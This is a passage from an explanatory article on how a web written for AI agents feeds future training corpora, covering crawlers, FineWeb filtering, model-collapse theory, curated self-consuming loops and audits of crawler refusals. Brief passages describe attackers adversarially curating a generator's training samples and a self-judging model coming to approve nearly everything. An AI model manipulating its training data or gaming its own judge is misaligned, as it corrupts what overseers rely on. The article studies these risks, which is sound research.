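# How a web written for AI agents changes the data future models learn from

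## How web pages become training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. A developer gathers a very large body of text, called a corpus, and adjusts the model to better predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Much of that text comes from the public web. For most of the web's history, people wrote pages for other people to read. AI agents, programs that look things up and carry out tasks for a user, now do much of the reading, and site owners have begun to write, copy, price and restrict their pages with those agents in mind. The resulting pages, files and interfaces make up the agent-facing web. They are also a source of training data for later models, so a change an owner makes for today's agents may affect the knowledge and values those models learn.

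The size of that effect depends on the steps between a page and a finished model, and on how much say the page's owner has at each step. Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a bridge closing.

### Crawling

A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, first has to collect the article. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic crawl the web themselves, but many builders of corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has published snapshots of the web since 2007, because crawling the whole web is expensive. The paper's own corpus, FineWeb, is English text that a team at the AI company Hugging Face filtered from 96 of those snapshots. FineWeb is the example here because its team documented every step, whereas commercial developers mostly keep their methods secret. A private pipeline may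 differ from FineWeb's at any point.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that Common Crawl makes up over 80% of the corpora behind GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Each Common Crawl snapshot holds only a fraction of the web, though, so a given article may be in one and missing from the next.

Only some of the programs that download the article do so for training. Cloudflare (2026), whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, sorts AI crawlers by whether they collect training data, index pages for search, or act in real time on a person's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic both run a separate program for each purpose.

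| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Where the article's text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A store of text from which the company may train models |
| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | An index that the chatbot's search feature consults |
| A user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | The conversation in which the user asked |

The newspaper can admit some of these crawlers and refuse others in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. Many sites do nothing to enforce their bans. When the data firm HasData tested sites that ban GPTBot, 39.5% of them served it a page anyway, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Sites can enforce a ban more firmly by blocking crawlers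 at the network level, a service Cloudflare offers.

The rules are also looser for some programs than for others. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person made the request. PPC Land reports that this policy changed in an edit on 9 December 2025. Anthropic lets site owners block Claude-User. Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both search and AI features, but a newspaper can add a rule for Google-Extended. Search Engine Journal reports that this rule controls whether Google trains its Gemini models on the newspaper's pages or grounds their answers in them. The rule does not affect how the pages appear in Google Search.

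A block on a crawler applies only to future collection. Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot as covering a site's future material, and Common Crawl's old snapshots remain available. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those pages. If the newspaper blocks crawlers tomorrow, corpus builders can still use the bridge article from last year's snapshot.

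### From a downloaded page to a corpus

The crawler downloads each page as code, which mixes the article with menus, adverts and cookie notices. An extraction program then has to separate out the article. Penedo and colleagues judged that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too much of the clutter, so they extracted text from the raw pages with trafilatura, an open-source tool. Test models trained on the result scored higher. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of building corpora, reports that better extraction raised its combined benchmark score by at least 2.5 points. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a harsher clean-up, which also deleted navigation buttons, calls to action and every web address. That clean-up would strip the link to the engineers' report from the bridge article but leave its words intact.

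The owner has real influence here, if mostly by accident. Ordinary paragraphs tend to survive extraction, and words inside an image do not.

FineWeb then drops addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, keeps pages that a language classifier scores at 0.65 or higher for English, and removes very repetitive text. Roughly 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps. About 40% of Common Crawl documents pass the language test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which built a corpus in other languages from the rest.

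The program then removes duplicates, a step that matters to anyone who hopes to keep an article out of a corpus. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. Let *s* be the number of five-word runs that two documents share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. The program keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates.

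If ten other sites reprint the bridge article word for word, deduplication keeps one of the eleven copies, which may not be the newspaper's. If the newspaper has blocked the crawler, the copy kept is a reprint. A thorough paraphrase shares few five-word sequences with the original, so it will almost always count as a new document.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the test models. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths they had removed, and contained more adverts and strings of keywords. They then chose to remove duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. As a result, a page that stays online and open to crawlers can enter the corpus again with every snapshot that captures it, which gives such pages more weight.

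The quality filters applied next are crude. FineWeb discards a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These three rules removed about 22% of the tokens in a trial. Other rules, borrowed from an older corpus called C4, drop pages that contain placeholder text or a curly bracket. None of the rules checks whether a page is accurate or whether a person wrote it. Pages written in full sentences pass easily, but bare lists may not. The finished corpus has 15 trillion tokens.

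FineWeb-Edu also filters pages by content, using a language model's judgement. The team had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on school-level knowledge. They then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and kept every document it rated 3 or higher. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb. Models trained on them did much better on exam-style tests, with accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rising from 46% to 57%. The selection also shifted the subject matter towards education, history and politics and away from business, entertainment and travel, so a newspaper's background article on why bridges fail is more likely to be kept than its restaurant reviews.

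Developers usually mix the filtered web text with books, Wikipedia, research papers and, increasingly, licensed material. They set the proportions, and a content owner can directly influence the mix only by selling them a licence.

### Training

In pretraining, the long first stage, the model goes through the corpus once or a few times. The bridge article slightly adjusts billions of the model's numerical settings, and the newspaper has no practical way to undo the change. Facts that many pages repeat affect the model more than facts that appear once.

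In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by training it further on worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. Cloudflare's definition of a training crawler includes crawlers that gather text for this stage, so a site owner who refuses training crawlers nominally refuses this use too. But much of the material is conversations and ratings that no site owner controls. Post-training can also mask or redirect what the model learned in pretraining. This complicates the evidence, because researchers often test corpora on models that have had no post-training, as Penedo and colleagues did.

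### How text fetched for an answer can reach a corpus

Retrieval, the fetching of pages while a model answers a question, does not change the model. When someone asks a chatbot whether the bridge is open, ChatGPT-User downloads the article and the model uses its text to write a reply. If someone asks again in a new conversation, ChatGPT-User must download the article again. A study of how retrieved pages affect a chatbot's answers is therefore not, on its own, evidence about what models learn in training.

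Crawling for search and crawling for training are not fully separate. In the simplest case, a site allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, and OpenAI may then use a single crawl for both purposes.

Web text can also enter training data through stored chats. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations without further curation, this could include text from a site that blocks GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User. They do not measure whether this happens. How much it matters depends on what each company keeps and filters, and outsiders know little about that.

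Reposting can happen without the AI company's cooperation. A reader can paste the chatbot's summary of the bridge article into a forum, or an aggregator can copy the whole article, and the newspaper's robots.txt doesn't apply to either site.

AI systems also write web pages from what they have retrieved. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting loop "epistemic recursion", in which agents read AI-written pages to produce more pages, and the text drifts away from anything a person checked. The paper proposes a redesign of the web and does not measure the size of the loop. FineWeb's arithmetic suggests why the loop would be hard to filter out, since twenty paraphrases of one article would mostly pass as twenty documents. An error in the original would then appear in the training data as if twenty sources agreed on it.

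### How much of the reading machines do

Cloudflare publishes the most widely quoted figures. In the company's 2026 report, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear put non-human traffic at more than half of the total. Of crawler requests in June 2026, they found that 52% were for training, up from 22% in spring 2025, and over 36% came from crawlers that mix purposes. Cloudflare sells controls for blocking and charging crawlers, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, has spoken to investors of charging agents "fractions of a penny for every request", as The Stack reported. The company gains if site owners take its figures seriously, which is a reason to look at them closely.

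"Non-human" is a much wider category than AI. It includes search engine crawlers and performance-monitoring tools, and SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that such ordinary bots overtook people more than a decade ago. Prince himself called the data "a bit messy". The data can also undercount AI agents, because those that drive a normal browser and imitate a person can escape detection (Fortune, 2026).

Training's share of AI crawler requests has risen, but probably by less than the 30 points the headline figures suggest. Cloudflare has twice changed how it classifies crawlers, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Under the classification in force on 1 October, training made up 32.6% of requests in the second quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later, a gain of 17 points. The share peaked at 52.7% in June and had fallen to a provisional 44% by September. An older Cloudflare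 figure of nearly 80%, from *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), is not comparable because that count had no category for mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot.

These figures count requests, and a requested page may never enter a training corpus. But they show that training crawlers also download pages that owners have tuned for agents. In September 2026, search-index crawlers and user-triggered fetches, which can put a site into a chatbot's answer, made up about 14% of AI crawler requests, while dedicated training crawlers made three times as many.

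### Four responses of site owners

Some owners refuse crawlers or charge them. Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those on an approved list, Digiday reports. On new domains that keep its default settings, Cloudflare has blocked training and agent crawlers from pages with adverts since 15 September 2026. Later corpora lack a refusing site's new articles but keep its old ones, and sites that did not refuse make up a larger share. Since the owners who refuse are not a random sample, refusal can change the mix of material as well as reduce the amount. Under licences, Le Monde and the Wall Street Journal admit OpenAI's crawlers but turn others away, so the same article may reach one company's models and not another's.

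Others publish machine copies (plain-text versions of their pages for AI systems) or an llms.txt file that summarises the site. A training crawler may collect these instead of the original pages or alongside them. Duplicate removal would usually discard an exact copy but not a summary, so a model could learn the bridge story from a summary that leaves out the engineers' doubts.

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. A hotel might rewrite its page to state that it is the best choice for stranded travellers. The hotel's aim is to be recommended in current AI answers, but a crawler gathering training data also collects the new wording. If enough hotels do the same, a later model could absorb the tone and the claims from its training data, without retrieving the pages.

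Filling web pages with AI-written text is cheap. The text is fluent, well punctuated and divided into paragraphs, qualities that the filters for the FineWeb training dataset favor. The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu was trained on scores from a language model. Later models would then train partly on the output of earlier ones, which researchers have found can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

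## What theory predicts about models learning from a web they influence

Most theory about training on AI-written text concerns model collapse. In the best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked what would happen to later versions of GPT once language models had written much of the text online. They described a decline in two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the original data, such as rare words and obscure facts. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

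The main cause is sampling error. A model writes a finite amount of text, so some rare items will be missing by chance. If a phrase occurs once in every million sentences and a model writes half a million, the phrase will probably not appear, and a successor trained only on those sentences cannot learn it. Two other errors, which more data would not fix, add to this one. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may have biases of its own.

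To test the idea on language, the team took OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They used that model to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and continued for nine generations. Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

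### Why variety shrinks

The effect appears even when the real data are just numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ². The first model is a normal curve fitted to *n* of these numbers, with their average as its mean and their average squared distance from that mean as its variance. The second model is fitted the same way, but only to *n* new numbers drawn from the first curve.

The fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. The fitted mean comes from the same *n* numbers, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and the distances are too short. The expected variance is therefore 1 − 1/*n* times what it should be. Each round applies that factor again, so after *t* rounds

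expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × σ².

With *n* = 100 and *t* = 100, about 37% of the original variance is left. The fitted mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the true mean grows to 63% of σ², which equals the variance lost. If a hundred laboratories ran this procedure separately, each would end up with a narrow curve centered in a different place.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays at σ² forever. The variance still goes to zero with probability one, as Shumailov and colleagues proved for this corrected estimate. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses the process in detail. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. A long product of such factors usually shrinks, because a 10% fall and a 10% rise together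 leave a 1% loss, but a few runs with enormous variance keep the average at σ². For *n* = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, compared with about 13% for the uncorrected estimate.

Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. A word's chance of surviving depends on how often it occurs in the original corpus. By their formula, a word that occurs once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, one that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that occurs a hundred times is almost certain to survive. Real language models do more than count words, so these percentages do not apply to GPT, but the pattern probably does. Common knowledge could outlast any plausible number of model generations, while a fact that appears on a single page could vanish in the first few.

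### Replacing old data or keeping it

All of this assumes that each generation's text replaces everything before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared that assumption with a milder one, in which old data stay and synthetic data are added to them.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. A first model learns a linear rule from *T* real examples, each with *d* input features and a label that contains noise of variance σ². The model then produces new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If new labels replace old ones, the test error after *n* rounds is

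σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*,

a result that Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved. If the data accumulate, the last factor changes from *n* to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*². That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The reason is dilution. The batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pile, so its noise moves the fitted rule by 1/*i* as much, and the squared error falls to 1/*i*².

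At ten rounds, counting the first fit to real data as round one, the error is 10 times its starting value if new synthetic data replace the old data, and 1.55 times if they are added to the old data. Adding data also gives later models more to train on, which could explain the difference by itself. The team therefore worked out an intermediate case, in which synthetic data still replace the old data but the dataset grows each round.

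| Round | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by a growing synthetic set | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

More synthetic data slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

The same pattern appeared when the team trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Replacing the data each generation raised the error on unseen stories, while accumulating it kept the error level or lowered it. The stories treated as real data were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An image generator's error still rose slowly with accumulation, and the faces it drew kept broad features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories.

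Accumulation describes web corpora better, since Common Crawl's old snapshots stay available when a new model comes out. However, a developer with a fixed budget may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. In experiments with this kind of sampling, error appeared to level off, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

### What counts as collapse

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. Under some definitions, any rise in error is collapse. Others require error to grow without limit, variety to fall to zero, or the tails of the distribution to disappear. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In it, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Even the theorem from *Nature* combines unlimited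 error growth with vanishing tails. The error grows because the mean wanders, and the vanishing tails contribute nothing to that growth.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the average performance of future models will not crash, since developers keep old data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some of the rare material in the tails of the data, though they call it "unclear" how much and how quickly. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are defending a position they already held. Their distinction between average performance and the tails is still useful, because a model can keep its average score and be unable to answer questions about a particular bridge in a particular town.

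Results from 2026 mostly support the milder view, with one exception. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) revisits the bell curve example and proves that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse. The share can even shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough, although the estimates improve more slowly as it falls. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers many models that learn from one another. In that setting, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, provided that its sources are stable.

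The exception is *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies a common type of image generator. Even with a fixed share of fresh real data in every round, a single approximation in the procedure, called truncation, makes the output drift away from the real data. The results probably differ because truncation introduces a systematic error, which pushes the output in the same direction every round. The bell-curve model can represent the true distribution exactly, so its only errors are random, and real data average those out.

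### When someone chooses what survives

A web written for agents has its own systematic bias, because people and classifiers can select which model outputs enter the next corpus. The simple versions of both replacement and accumulation assume that the next corpus receives a random sample of what the last model wrote. But a hotel owner may ask a chatbot for ten descriptions and publish the one that agents recommend most often. A corpus builder may then filter pages with a classifier that imitates a language model's judgement, as FineWeb-Edu's does. Choices like these bias the data in the same direction each round, so adding more data does not cancel the bias.

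Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when generative models train on their own curated output. Their motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and one public dataset collects only the enlarged pictures.

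In their mathematical version, the current model produces *K* samples. A curator assigns each sample *x* a reward *r*(*x*), a measure of how much the curator likes it, and picks one sample with probability proportional to e^*r*(*x*). The next model trains only on the picks. When *K* is large, the share of each kind of sample changes by the rule

new share of *x* = old share of *x* × e^*r*(*x*) / (average of e^*r* over all samples).

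Small preferences compound over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose that 10% of hotel pages are promotional and the rest are plain, and that a curator choosing between one of each picks the promotional page 55% of the time. If the curator always chooses between two pages, the promotional share reaches 23% after ten rounds. If the curator has the same preference but chooses among a very large number of pages, the share reaches 45% after ten rounds and 86% after twenty.

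Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward rises in every round as long as rewards still differ. It approaches the highest value present at the start, and outputs with lower rewards disappear. They also compared this process with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a post-training method that trains a model towards answers people prefer, with a penalty for straying from the original model. For large *K*, training on curated output for *t* rounds gives the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. Pretraining on a curated web could therefore shift what a model favours much as post-training does, but towards preferences that no developer chose.

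The effect would be weaker on the real web than in the theorem. The theorem assumes that rejected samples disappear, but pages that agents ignore usually stay online, where training crawlers can still collect them. A chatbot's choice of pages to cite also affects the corpus only indirectly, mainly when owners rewrite their pages in response. A classifier that filters the training corpus is much closer to the theorem's curator.

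### When the curator is a model

Ferbach and colleagues already used a model as curator in their experiments. They retrained an image generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and let a separate image classifier decide which outputs to keep. When the reward was the classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded any picture the classifier could label confidently, whatever its class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven. The mix stayed roughly even when curated pictures made up only a third of the training data and real ones made up the rest.

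Using models to curate training data can also help. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on just 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degenerated unless a verifier accepted or rejected each sample, in which case they became about as sharp as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. For a regression version of the problem, Yi and colleagues proved that the retrained model converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", which is its best estimate of the truth, including any errors. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up. Unless the verifier is perfect, the early gains level off and may reverse.

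This suggests that chatbots' selection of web pages would help on subjects they can judge fairly well, such as long division, and do harm on those they judge poorly, such as a local engineer's claims about a bridge. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes the related point that when a model trains on its own filtered output, errors concentrate where the filter cannot detect them.

These results apply to a curator whose preferences stay fixed. On an agent-facing web, those preferences can change, because each new chatbot trains on a corpus that the last one influenced and then becomes the curator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a similar loop in which the curators are people whose preferences change along with the model. It lists drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity as the main risks, and finds that real data help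 to stabilise the loop.

The feedback loop is tightest when one model both writes answers and judges them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies this in reinforcement learning, not in web corpora, and finds that without safeguards the judge can come to approve nearly everything. Because the writer and judge share biases, the judge may most overrate the answers that are easiest to write. The loop is looser on the web, where several companies' models read the pages and site owners have their own aims. But those models learn from overlapping corpora, and if they also prefer AI-written text to human-written text, they will tend to make similar choices.

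### Models that change their own data

Curation theory still assumes that the model generates all the data in the loop, but much of the agent-facing web will come from people who adjust their own pages to suit a model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a more general framework that covers this case. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, when a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely.

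In the framework, a model with settings θ leads to a data distribution D(θ). The developer retrains on that data and gets new settings, which change the data again. A stable point is a model that already fits the data it leads to as well as possible, so retraining returns the same model. In symbols, θ* is stable if it minimises the average error on D(θ*).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to hotel pages. Suppose a model predicts what share of hotel pages use the words "the best choice". If it predicts 50%, the true share is 70%. Owners copy the wording they see AI answers favour, so each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true share by a quarter of a point. A developer who trains on the existing pages gets a model that predicts 70%. Owners respond, and the true share rises to 75%. Retraining raises the prediction to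 75%, and the share moves to 76.25%, then to 76.56% after another round. The process settles at 76.7%, where the prediction matches the true share.

An evaluator who tested the model at the stable point would find it perfectly calibrated and see no sign that it had influenced anything. But a model can have a lower average error away from the stable point. If it predicted 90%, it would push the true share to 80%, and its average squared error would be 0.170, against 0.179 at the stable point. Its prediction would be wrong by ten points, but the pages would be more alike and so easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not find this solution, though a developer who accounted for the model's influence when optimising it could. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable point has the highest average error of any possible model.

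Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the data change little enough in response to the model, with ε < γ/β. Here ε is how much the data change for a given change in the model's settings, γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how abruptly the slope of the error can change. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The use of a spam phrase on the web could alternate in the same way if site owners adopted it when it influenced models and dropped it when it did not.

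*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee does not hold if any of its conditions fails. One condition is that a model's error be a strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, function of its parameters, which is not true of large neural networks. For language models, the framework can therefore describe possible outcomes but not predict which one will occur.

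### What the predictions depend on

The share of old data matters in all these theories. In the hotel example, the whole corpus responded to the model. If 90% of it were old pages that never change, retraining would settle at 70.5% instead of 76.7%. Old pages offer less protection as new ones accumulate, and they protect only the subjects they cover. Last year's snapshots can keep a model accurate about long division, but they contain nothing about a bridge that closes next year. For new events, the only text unaffected by the model is what people write now, and a model learns from it only if the sites that publish it allow training crawlers.

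How much real data is enough depends on how heavily the curator filters. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, but their proof requires curated output to make up less than 1/*K* of the training mix, where *K* is the number of samples the curator picks from. That means less than half with two samples, less than a quarter with Midjourney's four, and less than 1% with a hundred. The loop may well stay stable above these thresholds, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. AI makes strong filtering easy, because a page's owner can use it to generate and test a hundred versions of the page.

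The outcome also depends on who selects the data. The theorem assumes a single reward, but many curators with different tastes would partly offset one another. A few widely used chatbots come much closer to a single curator than thousands of editors did. Some curators may be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who manipulated which samples an image generator learned from. Adding real images pulled the output back towards the real data, but a limited number of them did not stop the attack.

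## Audits of which websites refuse AI crawlers

Robots.txt is a public file, so researchers can count the sites that use it to refuse training crawlers. They can also roughly date many of these refusals from past versions of the file in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's library of old web pages.

### The first large audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 domains whose text appears in three public corpora made from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the team collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

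By the end of that period, over 5% of C4's tokens came from sites whose robots.txt fully refused at least one major AI crawler. Among C4's largest and most actively maintained sources, the share of tokens was over 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of the whole corpus.

The 5% and the 28% differ because large sites refuse far more often than small ones. C4 draws on nearly 16 million domains, most of them run by small organizations, businesses and individuals, few of whom had written rules for AI crawlers. The 28% covers only the 2,000 domains with the most text. Across the three corpora, half of the largest sources were news sites, compared with 5% of the random sample, and news publishers refused most often. Among the largest sources, the share of news text from sites that fully refused AI crawlers rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

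The 45% figure is higher because it counts legal terms, which are often broad. A hotel's terms might forbid all automated copying in a clause that long predates chatbots. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. The estimate also has a margin of about 15 points either way. Most crawlers do not follow terms of service, so the figure is a better guide to the legal risk of using the text than to what a crawler would miss.

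Even the robots.txt figures overstate the loss to any one developer, because the audit counted a domain as closed if it refused any of seven organizations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Among C4's largest sources, sites that refused OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those that refused Common Crawl held only 13.3% and those that refused Meta held 4.1%. Someone building a new corpus from Common Crawl would therefore have lost about half as much as the 28% suggests. The audit estimates how much of C4's text a crawler that obeys robots.txt could no longer collect again. C4 itself lost nothing, since its text dates from a crawl in April 2019.

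Some of the differences between companies were accidental. Site owners have to list the AI crawlers they want to refuse by name. 
In 4.5% of cases, sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic does not recognize, but left out its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

### Which sites refuse

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, using a list based on Google Chrome's records. GPTBot was the most often refused AI crawler, at 10.6% of sites, followed by Common Crawl's CCBot at 9.5% and ClaudeBot at 9.1%, while 4.0% refused Google's search crawler. Popular sites refused GPTBot more often, with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand doing so. The rate also varied by subject. It was above 14% for news and entertainment, 9.0% for education and 4.0% for shopping.

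They then looked at 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had scored for political leaning and factual accuracy, and found very large differences among them.

| MBFC rating | Outlets that refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

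A newspaper that asked the engineers why the bridge closed is therefore more likely than not to block GPTBot, while a site that blames the closure on a secret plot almost certainly allows it.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar gap with a different method. They used MBFC's ratings to select 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, then checked each site's robots.txt file for 63 AI crawlers and agents. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones fully refused at least one AI crawler. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have the file. If sites without one are counted as open, the rates are 58% and 7%.

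In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler. Four months later, half did. Refusals of GPTBot levelled off, at 52.8% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later. Most of the change in that year came from publishers refusing other crawlers. Refusals of ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.2%, and refusals of CCBot from 40.6% to 48.3%. Many of these sites therefore refused OpenAI's crawler before they refused Anthropic's.

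### Popularity, ratings and blocks at the server

Popularity could explain some of the gap, since popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often and reputable news sites tend to be more popular than misinformation sites. Reputable news sites may also have more staff to maintain a robots.txt file and more to gain from selling a licence.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested whether popularity explains why reputable sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. They compared the popularity of the refusing sites in each group. The two groups looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites and diverged below that, so they concluded that popularity alone does not explain the difference. But the comparison leaves out sites that do not refuse, so it cannot show whether a reputable site refuses more often than an equally popular misinformation site. Of the 14 misinformation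 sites they could reach in the top 10,000, four (29%) refused an AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, which suggests that popularity matters a good deal, though 14 sites are too few to say much.

Among the largest outlets, refusal is only loosely connected with reputation. Press Gazette reports that, in one analysis, 34% of the 50 biggest news sites refused all 11 AI bots and 14% admitted all of them. The sites that refused every bot included the BBC and The New York Times, but also the Daily Mail and the New York Post. Those that admitted every bot included Fox News and GB News, but also Politico and The Independent.

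Both academic studies also have the weakness of relying on MBFC, whose ratings are human judgements and mostly cover English-language outlets. If MBFC tends to give high marks to large, established publishers, both studies would have the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti have one result that does not use MBFC. They took scores for about 15,000 domains from earlier research, which had matched Twitter accounts to US voter records to measure whether Democrats or Republicans shared links to each domain. Of the domains that both parties shared in similar proportions, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of domains with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, balanced and one-sided domains had refused CCBot at nearly the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%. The gap therefore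 seems to be a response to AI, but it is much smaller than the gap between MBFC's categories. It also concerns political balance and does not directly measure accuracy.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues got a contrary result when they tested for blocking at the server, where a site returns an error to any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. They requested every homepage under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked it. Under the older name Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Hosting and security companies may do some of this blocking by default, whatever a site's owner thinks of AI training. The two kinds of site could be about equally open to a crawler that ignores robots.txt and is stopped only by these errors.

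### How selective refusal changes a corpus

The effect of these refusals on a corpus depends on the difference between the two groups' rates. Suppose good sources supply a share *p* of the available text and refuse at rate *b*, while all other sources refuse at rate *c*. After the refusals, *p*(1 − *b*) of the good text and (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) of the rest can still be collected. The new share of good text is

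*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

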